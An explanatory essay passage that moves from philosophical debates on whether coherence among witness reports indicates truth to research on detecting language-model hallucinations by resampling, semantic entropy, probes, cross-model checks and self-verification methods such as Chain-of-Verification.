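Overlap and Shogenji's measure can rank two cases in opposite orders. *Why Coherence Matters* (Hartmann and Trpin, 2023) describes a man and a woman whom witnesses report seeing at a party. In the first version, both were likely to come, but the woman tends to avoid the man. In the second, both were unlikely to come, but she enjoys his company. Overlap is higher in the first version, at 0.55 against 0.26. Shogenji's measure is higher in the second, at 3.6 against 0.95, and Hartmann and Trpin also judge that the reports fit together better there. They propose a measure that divides the actual overlap by the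 overlap the claims would have if they were unrelated.

### How a penguin makes a story more coherent and less probable

Adding a detail to a story cannot make the story more likely to be true, because one more thing has to be true. But it can make the story more coherent. For example, "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly until someone adds "Tweety is a penguin".

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that greater coherence does not make a set of beliefs more likely to be true. In their example, a detective has strong evidence against a suspect, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away. The detective then learns that the suspect has an identical twin, which removes the conflict. The longer story is more coherent but less probable than the shorter one, because it adds a claim that could be false.

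Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison leaves out part of the evidence. The detective also knows that people have reported the claims. The comparison should therefore use the probability of the claims given the reports, which can be higher for the longer story.

A formula from Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, shows how. Let a₀ be the prior probability that none of the claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, a₂ that exactly two are, and so on. Let x be the chance that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the chance if it is true. For equally reliable, independent witnesses who each report one claim:

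P(all claims true | all reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …)

Each false claim brings in another factor of x, because it requires another witness to have made a false report.

Suppose that of 1,000 pets, 500 are birds and 500 cannot fly, but only ten are birds that cannot fly, and nine of those ten are penguins. The witnesses are as reliable as those in the John example, so x is 0.2/0.6, or one third.

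| | Bird, cannot fly | Bird, cannot fly, penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Overlap | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Shogenji | 0.04 | 4 |
| Probability after an independent report of each claim | 0.030 | 0.076 |

The longer story is less probable beforehand but more probable after the reports, because if Tweety is an ordinary flying bird, two reports have to be wrong instead of one. But if the third witness would have said "penguin" regardless of the facts, the longer story would have a probability of 0.027, slightly below the shorter one's 0.030. The overlap measure falls when the penguin claim is added, and Hartmann and Trpin point out that it can never rise when a story gains a claim.

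### The impossibility results

Philosophers call a coherence measure truth-conducive if a more coherent set of reported claims is also more probable, given the reports, than a less coherent set, other things being equal. The comparison assumes that the witnesses are independent and do better than guessing, but are not perfect. Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure is truth-conducive even under these favourable conditions. Their 2006 paper gives a short version of the proof, using two sets of three claims.

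| Prior probability that | none is false | one is false | two are false | all are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Set Y | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The argument has four steps:

1. A coherence measure depends only on the probabilities of the claims, so it ranks X and Y the same way whoever reports them.
2. With very reliable witnesses (x = 0.1), Y is more probable after the reports, at 0.65 against 0.61.
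3. With less reliable witnesses (x = 0.5), X is more probable, at 0.17 against 0.15.
4. Whichever set the measure ranks higher, there is a level of reliability at which that set is less probable.

The order reverses because the number of mistakes witnesses are likely to make depends on how reliable they are. Very reliable witnesses seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is one false claim, which is more likely in X. Less reliable witnesses often make two, and Y has a large probability of exactly two false claims. Calling the sets equally coherent doesn't solve the problem, because Bovens and Hartmann require equally coherent sets to be equally probable.

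*Solving the Riddle of Coherence* counts one set of statements as more coherent than another only if its measure ranks that set higher at every level of reliability. By this test, the story with the penguin is more coherent than the one without. The paper concludes that some sets cannot be ranked against each other by coherence.

Olsson's 2005 proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. It assumes that nobody knows at first whether they are reliable, so their agreement can also raise confidence in the witnesses' reliability. To illustrate this with the line-up example, suppose both witnesses name John. Each may have seen the culprit, and otherwise names a suspect at random. The table gives the probability that John is guilty.

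| Chance that each witness saw the culprit | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Shogenji's measure gives the agreement a value of 2 for two suspects and 10 for ten, so it gives the less probable case the higher value when the witnesses are probably guessing. A measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong in the bottom row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that no measure is truth-conducive if its value for such an agreement depends on how probable the claim was beforehand.

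The overlap measure is always 1 for complete agreement, so this proof does not apply to it. But Olsson had already found another counterexample. Suppose two witnesses both say that a die showed a one. In another case, 99 witnesses say it showed a one and a hundredth says it showed a one or a two. Overlap falls from 1 to 0.5, although the hundred witnesses are far more convincing than the two.

### Replies from coherentists

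Huemer later decided that his 1997 theorem did not refute coherentism. In a summary of his 2011 paper *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that conditional independence is too strict a requirement. Once one witness has reported A, a coherentist only needs the other to be more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

Suppose two witnesses each report A with probability 0.4, whether or not A is true. The probability that both report it is 0.30 if A is true and 0.16 if A is false. One report leaves the probability of A at its prior of 0.2, and two raise it to 0.32. But the probability of A also rises, to 0.26, if neither witness reports it. Huemer recognises that coherentists would not want shared silence to support a claim.

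He therefore also changes the definition of "no credibility". On his new definition, a report has no credibility if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it. This avoids the problem with silence, but Lewis's point then holds. Before the second witness speaks, the probability of A is an average over two cases. It is still 0.2 if the second witness does not confirm the report, and higher if the second witness does. The average is therefore above 0.2, so a single report already supports A.

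Duddy (2013) argues in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* that the theorems about worthless witnesses do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. Suppose two witnesses each report a robbery with probability 0.4 whether or not it happened. If it happened, they also give the true colour of the robber's umbrella, one of ten equally likely colours. If it didn't, they make up a colour. One report leaves the probability of a robbery at 0.2, but two reports of a robber with a green umbrella raise it to 0.71. The agreement does not create this credibility from nothing, because the first report was already some evidence for the detailed story. It raised the probability of a robbery by someone with a green umbrella from 0.02 to 0.2.

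Other critics, including Meijs and Douven, question what the impossibility results hold fixed. Sets X and Y in the table have the same witness reliability and the same probability that all three claims are true. Huemer argues that each individual claim should also have the same prior as its counterpart. That condition would exclude this example, because the three claims have an average prior of 0.28 in X and 0.42 in Y. Schupbach's 2008 "possibility result", which he refers to in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions* (2015), is another reply of this kind.

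However, a comparison proves less when it holds more fixed. If the individual priors are the same, Shogenji's measure is higher exactly when the claims are more likely to be true together beforehand, so it is hardly surprising that the set it rates as more coherent tends to be more probable afterwards. Olsson also objects that fixing these priors limits how coherent the claims can be, so the comparison no longer isolates coherence.

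A coherence measure can still be useful if it is usually right. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, treats coherence as a fallible sign of probability, and Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, compares measures as rules of thumb for people with partial knowledge. In his computer simulations, higher coherence usually came with higher probability for almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin defend coherence as probably the best guide to truth when more direct evidence is unavailable, but they too start from independent and partially reliable sources.

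Poston rejects the probabilistic approach to coherence and uses a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, which scores how well hypotheses explain the evidence. With one report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" get the same score. With several agreeing reports, truthfulness scores higher, as BonJour expected. The model may describe well how people reason about witnesses they know nothing about. But a high score doesn't change how often such witnesses are right. If they report A with probability 0.4 whether or not A is true, A will still be true in only one in five cases of agreement.

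### Incoherence as a warning

A lack of coherence can be a good reason to look for a mistake, even without a strict contradiction. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, give an example from 2011, when physicists in the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light. The result was statistically strong but clashed with relativity, and many physicists suspected an error. The cause turned out to be a faulty fibre-optic connection.

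Caution about results that conflict with accepted ones can also protect a mistake. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron that was slightly wrong because he used an incorrect figure for the viscosity of air. Later experiments often gave better values, but scientists tended to dismiss results that differed from his, which delayed the correction.

Trpin and Justin simulated agents who learn the probabilities of connected events, such as clouds, rain and wet grass, from repeated observations. Some agents accepted all the evidence, while others rejected any that would make their beliefs less coherent. Rejecting such evidence helped when many observations contained random errors, but it led the agents away from the truth when errors were few or were all in the same direction.

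### A headline and body by the same author

A headline and body by the same author are like one witness speaking twice. In the bridge notice, the headline mentions an inspection and the body adds that it found cracks. If the author is as reliable as the witnesses in the first column and the prior is 0.2, the headline raises the probability of an inspection to 0.43, and repeating the claim in the body doesn't change it. If the author would have mentioned an inspection whether or not one took place, the probability stays at 0.2. Asking a language model the same question again is similarly weak evidence, because the model may repeat its error. An entry in the engineer's log could raise the probability to 0.69 if the engineer is equally reliable and did not get the information from the notice.

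## Asking the same model many times

Conflicting answers to the same question cannot all be true. Several methods for finding errors in generated text therefore ask a language model the same question many times and treat disagreement between its answers as a sign that some may be wrong.

The answers can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next and draws one of them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives two examples. After "Lionel Messi is a", the word "footballer" has a high probability because Messi's name is common in the training text, so almost every attempt continues the same way. After "John Smith is a", many professions have similar probabilities, and each attempt may name a different one. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At 0 the model always takes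 the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT uses this variation to check a passage sentence by sentence. The model writes the passage once at temperature 0, then writes 20 more versions at temperature 1. A language model then answers whether each of the 20 versions supports each sentence of the original. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and a sentence's score is the average of its 20 answers. The sentence "She was born in Leeds" scores 0.25 if 15 versions support it and 0.90 if only two do, in which case the model probably made up the birthplace.

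Manakul and colleagues also tried comparisons that need less computation. One uses an entailment classifier. Another finds the word in each sentence that occurs least often across the versions, since an invented name or date may appear only once.

For the main test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. The researchers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. They then ranked the sentences by each method's score and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. A random ranking would get 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the version with an entailment classifier got 92.5. The best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities got 87.5.

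Outside text helped where the errors were harder to find. SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2 at picking out wholly false sentences in passages that were not entirely false, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 versions with a single paragraph from the person's real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65.3.

The method can also penalise true sentences. A version that never mentions the birthplace doesn't support the sentence about Leeds, so a correct detail that the model includes only occasionally can get a high score.

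### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a related measure, semantic entropy, for answers to questions. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further. The measure ignores differences in wording, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. It takes three steps:

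1. The model answers the question several times, usually ten.
2. The checker sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if, given the question, each entails the other.
3. The checker computes the entropy of the groups, which is higher the more the answers are spread out.

In the simplest version, p is the share of the answers in a group, and the sum has one term for each group:

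semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The standard version uses the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers instead of counting them. The two performed about equally well.

Suppose a checker asks a model ten times in which year a bridge opened, and the correct year is 1932. Seven answers say 1932, two say 1934 and one says 1928. The entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

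| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Seven say 1932, two say 1934, one says 1928 | 0.80 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |
| All ten say 1932, which is right | 0 |
| All ten say 1934, which is wrong | 0 |

The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so ten identical answers get the lowest possible value whether they are right or wrong.

Requiring entailment in both directions can also separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

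Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across five sets of questions and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The next best method, in which the model judged its own answer, had 0.698. Farquhar and colleagues also adapted semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4. Regenerating a sentence didn't work well, because the new sentence might describe a person's job instead of their family. So they split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that the claims would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions.

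Farquhar and his colleagues use the word "confabulations" for wrong answers that vary randomly when the model is asked the same question again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes name the protein KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Their method does not detect errors that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford press release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

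### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detectors do on errors that a model repeats. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it at temperature 0 and gives an answer with the same meaning in all 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. The questions came from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). For each model, the researchers built two test sets with equal numbers of errors. All the errors in one set were self-consistent, and all those in the other varied between samples.

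The table gives the AUROC of four kinds of detector on SciQ, with answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the detector uses | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| The model's internal state, read by a trained classifier | 0.92 | 0.79 |

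Results were similar on TriviaQA and for three other models, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 12B. Semantic entropy always scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones. It can do worse than guessing on repeated errors because they hardly vary from sample to sample, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious.

This result is partly circular, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agree and then tested a detector that looks for disagreement. The other three detectors don't compare samples, so their weaker results are more informative. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also addressed the circularity, in 12 experiments with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it word by word. Repeated errors were harder to detect even with a signal taken from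 the steps of a single answer.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes these errors as having low entropy and high confidence, the same statistical pattern as well-learned facts. If a false date appears in one model's training data as often as the true date appears in other models' data, that model's output may give no sign of the error.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer varying errors than the small ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues don't settle why repeated errors occur, but suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause.

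### Why the share of repeated errors matters

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to find unstable guesses, and its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors is good, so none of this shows that it fails at that task. They also argue that such guesses made up a large part of models' errors. Their average AUROC of 0.790 covers all errors, including the repeated ones that the method can't find, and semantic entropy still beat methods that can in principle find both kinds.

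How well the method works overall depends on the mix. Because AUROC compares random errors with random correct answers, the figure for all errors is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds. If r is the share of errors that repeat:

AUROC for all errors = r × AUROC for repeated errors + (1 − r) × AUROC for varying errors

Using the figures for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ and holding the correct answers fixed, the result is 0.80 if a fifth of the errors repeat and 0.63 if three fifths do. A detector that looks useful with one model can therefore look nearly useless with another.

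Some poor results since then could be partly due to a larger share of repeated errors. On the benchmark used in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached an AUROC of only 0.595, and the best approximation of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.579. But the paper promotes a rival detector, which combines 31 features and reached 0.825. It also doesn't separate repeated errors from varying ones in this comparison.

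Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, likewise found that single scores performed very differently across models and datasets, and they combined several scores to get steadier results. All of their scores measure how much samples differ, so the combination probably also misses errors that the model repeats across samples. Their labels also favour this kind of detector, because a question counts as answered correctly only if at least 18 of 20 samples are acceptable. Instability alone can therefore make a question count as a failure, even when 17 of its answers are acceptable.

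Most of these tests used older models. The models in Tan and colleagues' study date from 2024, and *When the Wrong Key Wins* (September 2026) still used Llama 3.1 8B to compare detectors. If the trend with model size has continued, repeated errors make up a larger share of today's leading models' mistakes. But the trend comes from two sets of short factual questions and from models much weaker than today's.

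### Changing the prompt

Resampling changes only the random draw. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) changed the prompt instead, testing 16 models, from GPT-J to Llama 3, on eight benchmarks. Most of the changes were slight. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they used 50 different orders for the six example questions that precede the real one. Wiki-FACTOR, built from Wikipedia, was the only benchmark where a program reworded the prompt itself, in ten ways.

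They found that different prompts lead to about the same accuracy but different answers on individual questions, which they call prompt multiplicity. The table gives results for four of the models. A question counts as changed if at least one version of the prompt led to a different choice.

| Model | Med-HALT: accuracy | Med-HALT: questions changed | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: questions changed |
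|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 28.2% | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| OPT 30B | 28.3% | 50.0% | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 60.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 31.0% | 39.3% | 17.1% |

These models' accuracy on Med-HALT typically changed by less than half a percentage point between prompts. Accuracy can stay that steady even when individual answers change. If reordering the options makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same.

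Because a single different answer in 20 was enough to count a question as changed, Ganesh and colleagues also used a more tolerant measure. It treats an answer as stable if two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same choice at least 80% of the time, which means at least 18 of the 20 prompts must agree. By this measure, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while those on Med-HALT were far more often unstable. The models gave stable correct answers to only about 15–20% of the questions on these two benchmarks, well below their usual accuracy.

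One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options, while Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, instead of amoxicillin. A doctor who reordered the options and asked again might notice the problem with Llama 3 8B, but the Instruct model's repeated answer would only make the wrong drug look more certain.

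Many stable errors on TruthfulQA repeat popular beliefs or stories. When asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama 3 8B Instruct named Rosa Parks. Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier, but her case is much less well known. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model answered that the mouse would probably want a glass of milk, as in a well-known picture book.

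Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness. They computed four detection scores for every answer. For each model, they averaged each score separately for correct and incorrect answers, and again for stable and unstable ones. They then tested whether the averages differed reliably across the 16 models. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, while the difference between correct and incorrect answers was significant in six.

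The scores differed between correct and incorrect answers in six of eight cases on the other two benchmarks, but in none on TruthfulQA, where wrong answers are often stable. The conclusion therefore fits TruthfulQA well but is too strong for the other two. The test also compares averages, which doesn't show how well a score sorts individual answers. None of the four scores uses resampling. One is named after SelfCheckGPT but comes only from asking the model whether its statement is correct. Tan and colleagues' results are more direct evidence about semantic entropy.

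Giving the models passages from Wikipedia reduced errors overall, but it also made some stable errors unstable. The search program often retrieved different passages for different wordings of the same question, and the answers changed with the passages.

### Checking only the key facts

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decoding Memories* that repeated sampling often takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. They made the sampling up to three times faster by reusing calculations when several answers begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is".

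ConFactCheck, the method in *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), uses fewer requests instead. It picks out key facts in an answer, such as names and numbers, and a small model writes a question for each one. Suppose an answer lists Argentina's football World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. One question might be "In which years did Argentina win the World Cup?" The language model answers each question once, at low temperature. If the new answer is 1978, 1986 and 2022, a judge model reports a mismatch.

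If the facts match, ConFactCheck compares the probabilities of the five most likely words at each position in the new answer. When these are nearly equal, it treats the match as a lucky guess and flags the fact anyway.

ConFactCheck needed 3.8 requests per answer on average, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. With Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the time from 13.4 to 9.5 seconds. The two methods were about equally accurate. Across four datasets, each tested with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, ConFactCheck did better in three comparisons, the best version of SelfCheckGPT in four, and they tied in one.

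Choosing facts rather than other words seems to matter less than the method's name suggests. When Gupta and colleagues picked words at random instead of names and numbers, the scores hardly changed. On one dataset, for example, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.72, and on another, Llama's scores were slightly higher.

One of ConFactCheck's recorded errors was arguably a success. A model correctly identified the Eisenhower Executive Office Building in Washington but added that it dates from 1952. Construction actually ran from 1871 to 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but this counted as a false alarm because the benchmark scored only the building's name.

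Asking about one fact at a time can expose a mistake the model made while writing a longer answer, but it doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong fact. A model that has learned 2006 as the year of Argentina's third title will give 2006 again, probably with high confidence, and pass both tests.

### Reading a second model's internal state

*When the Wrong Key Wins* considers comparison with external evidence the most direct way to detect errors that come from wrong knowledge. A second language model can provide some of this evidence if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Llama didn't necessarily answer the other 90.4% correctly, since it may have given one or more different wrong answers.

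They used the second model through a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. It works as follows:

1. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, but writes nothing.
2. A program records the model's internal state at the end of the answer, which is a long list of numbers from one of its layers.
3. The probe, trained on answers already labelled right or wrong, turns these numbers into an error score.
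4. The program combines this score with the score from a similar probe on the first model.

The combination is a weighted average, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose on separate examples:

final score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second model

If the first model's state gives an error score of 0.2, the second's gives 0.9 and λ is 0.85, the final score is 0.795. The second model's state can thus lead to a high final error score for an answer that scores low on the first model's state alone.

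Adding Qwen2.5 14B as the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 on Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors in SciQ. The gains ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 across all four models and both sets of questions. They ranged from 0.05 to 0.10 when the probe was trained on one set and tested on the other, which is closer to everyday use.

The next table compares different second models on the repeated errors of Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ. With only the first model's state, the AUROC was 0.825.

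| Second model | Second model's state alone | Combined | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The two small models do equally well alone, but the one from another family adds more, as one would expect if its mistakes overlap less with those of Qwen2.5 7B. But size matters more than family. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight is 1, so the first model's state adds nothing. Much of the gain may come from using a model with more knowledge, and a user with access to such a model could also ask it the original question.

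The probe takes much less compute than resampling, because the second model only reads the answer once. But it needs labelled examples for training and access to both models' internal states, which companies generally don't give to users of their commercial models.

### Errors that different models share

The 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models, and other studies found more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so today's leading models may share more errors than the pair Tan and colleagues tested.

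*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between the errors of each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82, averaging 0.77. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

These correlations are compatible with the 9.6% because they measure something different. Tan and colleagues counted only cases in which the second model also repeated the same wrong answer every time. A correlation between forecasts also includes small errors, and some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have given it too low a probability. But that applies to people as well, and their errors are far less alike than the models' errors.

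Models with correlated errors provide less evidence than their number suggests. If three forecasters make errors of similar size that correlate at 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error about as much as averaging 1.2 forecasters with uncorrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the range for human forecasters, three forecasters are equivalent to about 2.1 forecasters with uncorrelated errors.

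## Models that check their own answers

Asking a model again about a single fact can expose a slip in a longer answer, but not an error the model has learned. Self-checking methods also have the model revise its answer after examining it.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) developed a four-step method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, with the same language model carrying out every step.

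1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the facts in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It compares its answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

The researchers compared several versions of the third step. In the "joint" version, the model answers the questions while seeing the draft. In the "two-step" version, it sees all the questions but not the draft. In the "factored" version, it answers each question separately, without seeing the draft or the other questions.

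Hiding the draft matters because a language model chooses each word based on the text before it. If that text includes a claim that someone was born in New York, "New York" becomes a more probable answer to a question about the person's birthplace. If the claim is wrong, the model may repeat it and appear to confirm it.

In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City. When asked the verification question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly answered Chicago, so the revised list leaves her out.

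The wording of a checking question can lead the model to repeat its error. ChatGPT correctly answered "Where was JFK Jr born?" with Washington, D.C. But when asked "Was JFK Jr born in Boston, MA?", it said yes, even though the same reply said he was born in a Washington hospital. A yes-or-no question shows the model the suspected error again, even if the draft is hidden.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, a Meta model from 2023. The first three rows of the table use a scale from 0 to 1. The last row gives FactScore, roughly the percentage of facts that an automatic checker with access to Wikipedia found to be supported.

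| Task | Measure | Draft only | Checked with draft in view | Checked with draft hidden (factored) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List people in a given profession born in a given city | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| List members of a Wikipedia category, such as Mexican animated horror films | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Answer questions that have several short answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
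| Write a biography | FactScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Other versions did better still on two tasks. The two-step version reached a precision of 0.36 on the city lists. For biographies, FactScore rose to 71.4 when the model also labeled each fact as consistent or inconsistent with its new answers before revising.

Part of the improvement came from leaving things out. On the city lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. The biographies lost a smaller share of their correct facts. Multiplying the number of facts by FactScore suggests that the best version cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, and supported ones only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

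The method works when the model is more accurate at answering individual questions than at writing a draft. About 17% of the names in Llama's city lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. The final prompt describes the new answers as coming "from another source", although the same model wrote both the draft and the answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

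### Revising without knowing which answers are wrong

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested a simpler self-check on reasoning tasks. The model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only its wrong answers and had no chance to change a right one. When they removed this help, accuracy fell. The table shows accuracy in percent on school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

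| Model and test | First answer | Revised only if wrong | Revised twice without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Guessing alone could produce gains of this size on the everyday questions, which have five options. Once a wrong first answer is ruled out, two different guesses among the other four options will include the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with help. Guessing would have raised GPT-4 to 91.0%, more than the 85.5% it reached with help.

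In one maths problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. The researchers then told it to review its answer and "find problems", and it changed the total to $37.50.

That instruction implies that the answer is wrong, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral ones. GPT-4 Turbo started at 91.5% on the maths problems and ended at 90.0% or 91.0%, depending on the wording. With 200 questions, that loss of one to three answers could be chance. The evidence of harm is much stronger for weaker models, such as Llama 2, which fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%. Neither model improved on its starting accuracy with any of the three instructions.

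The extra computation can also be used to generate separate answers and take a majority vote. Copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's solutions reached 83.0% accuracy on the maths problems after nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

The two papers are compatible. Dhuliawala and colleagues broke a long answer into short questions, which the model answered more accurately. Huang and colleagues asked the model to judge the whole problem again, which was no easier than solving it the first time.

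### Models trained to reason

Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, typically by rewarding correct solutions. Some of these models check their work without being asked. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

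Qwen2.5 had also been through reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always teach a model to check its own answers. A phrase like "let me check" doesn't show that the check found anything.

The researchers tested whether a separate check helps by comparing 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. Each model solved problems and judged its own solutions and those of other models. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer.

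When a model checks its own answers, its acceptance is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, then accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 74 accepted answers, 54 are right, or 73%, which is 13 percentage points higher than without the check. If it accepted 36 of the wrong answers instead, 54 of the 90 accepted answers would be right, or 60%, the same as without the check.

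Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by other models in the same family, and most from checks by models in other families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

Earlier research found that older models gained more from checking their own answers when they had been trained with more computation. In the new study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 still gained something from self-checking, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing. Lu and colleagues suggest that these stronger models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check finds few additional errors.

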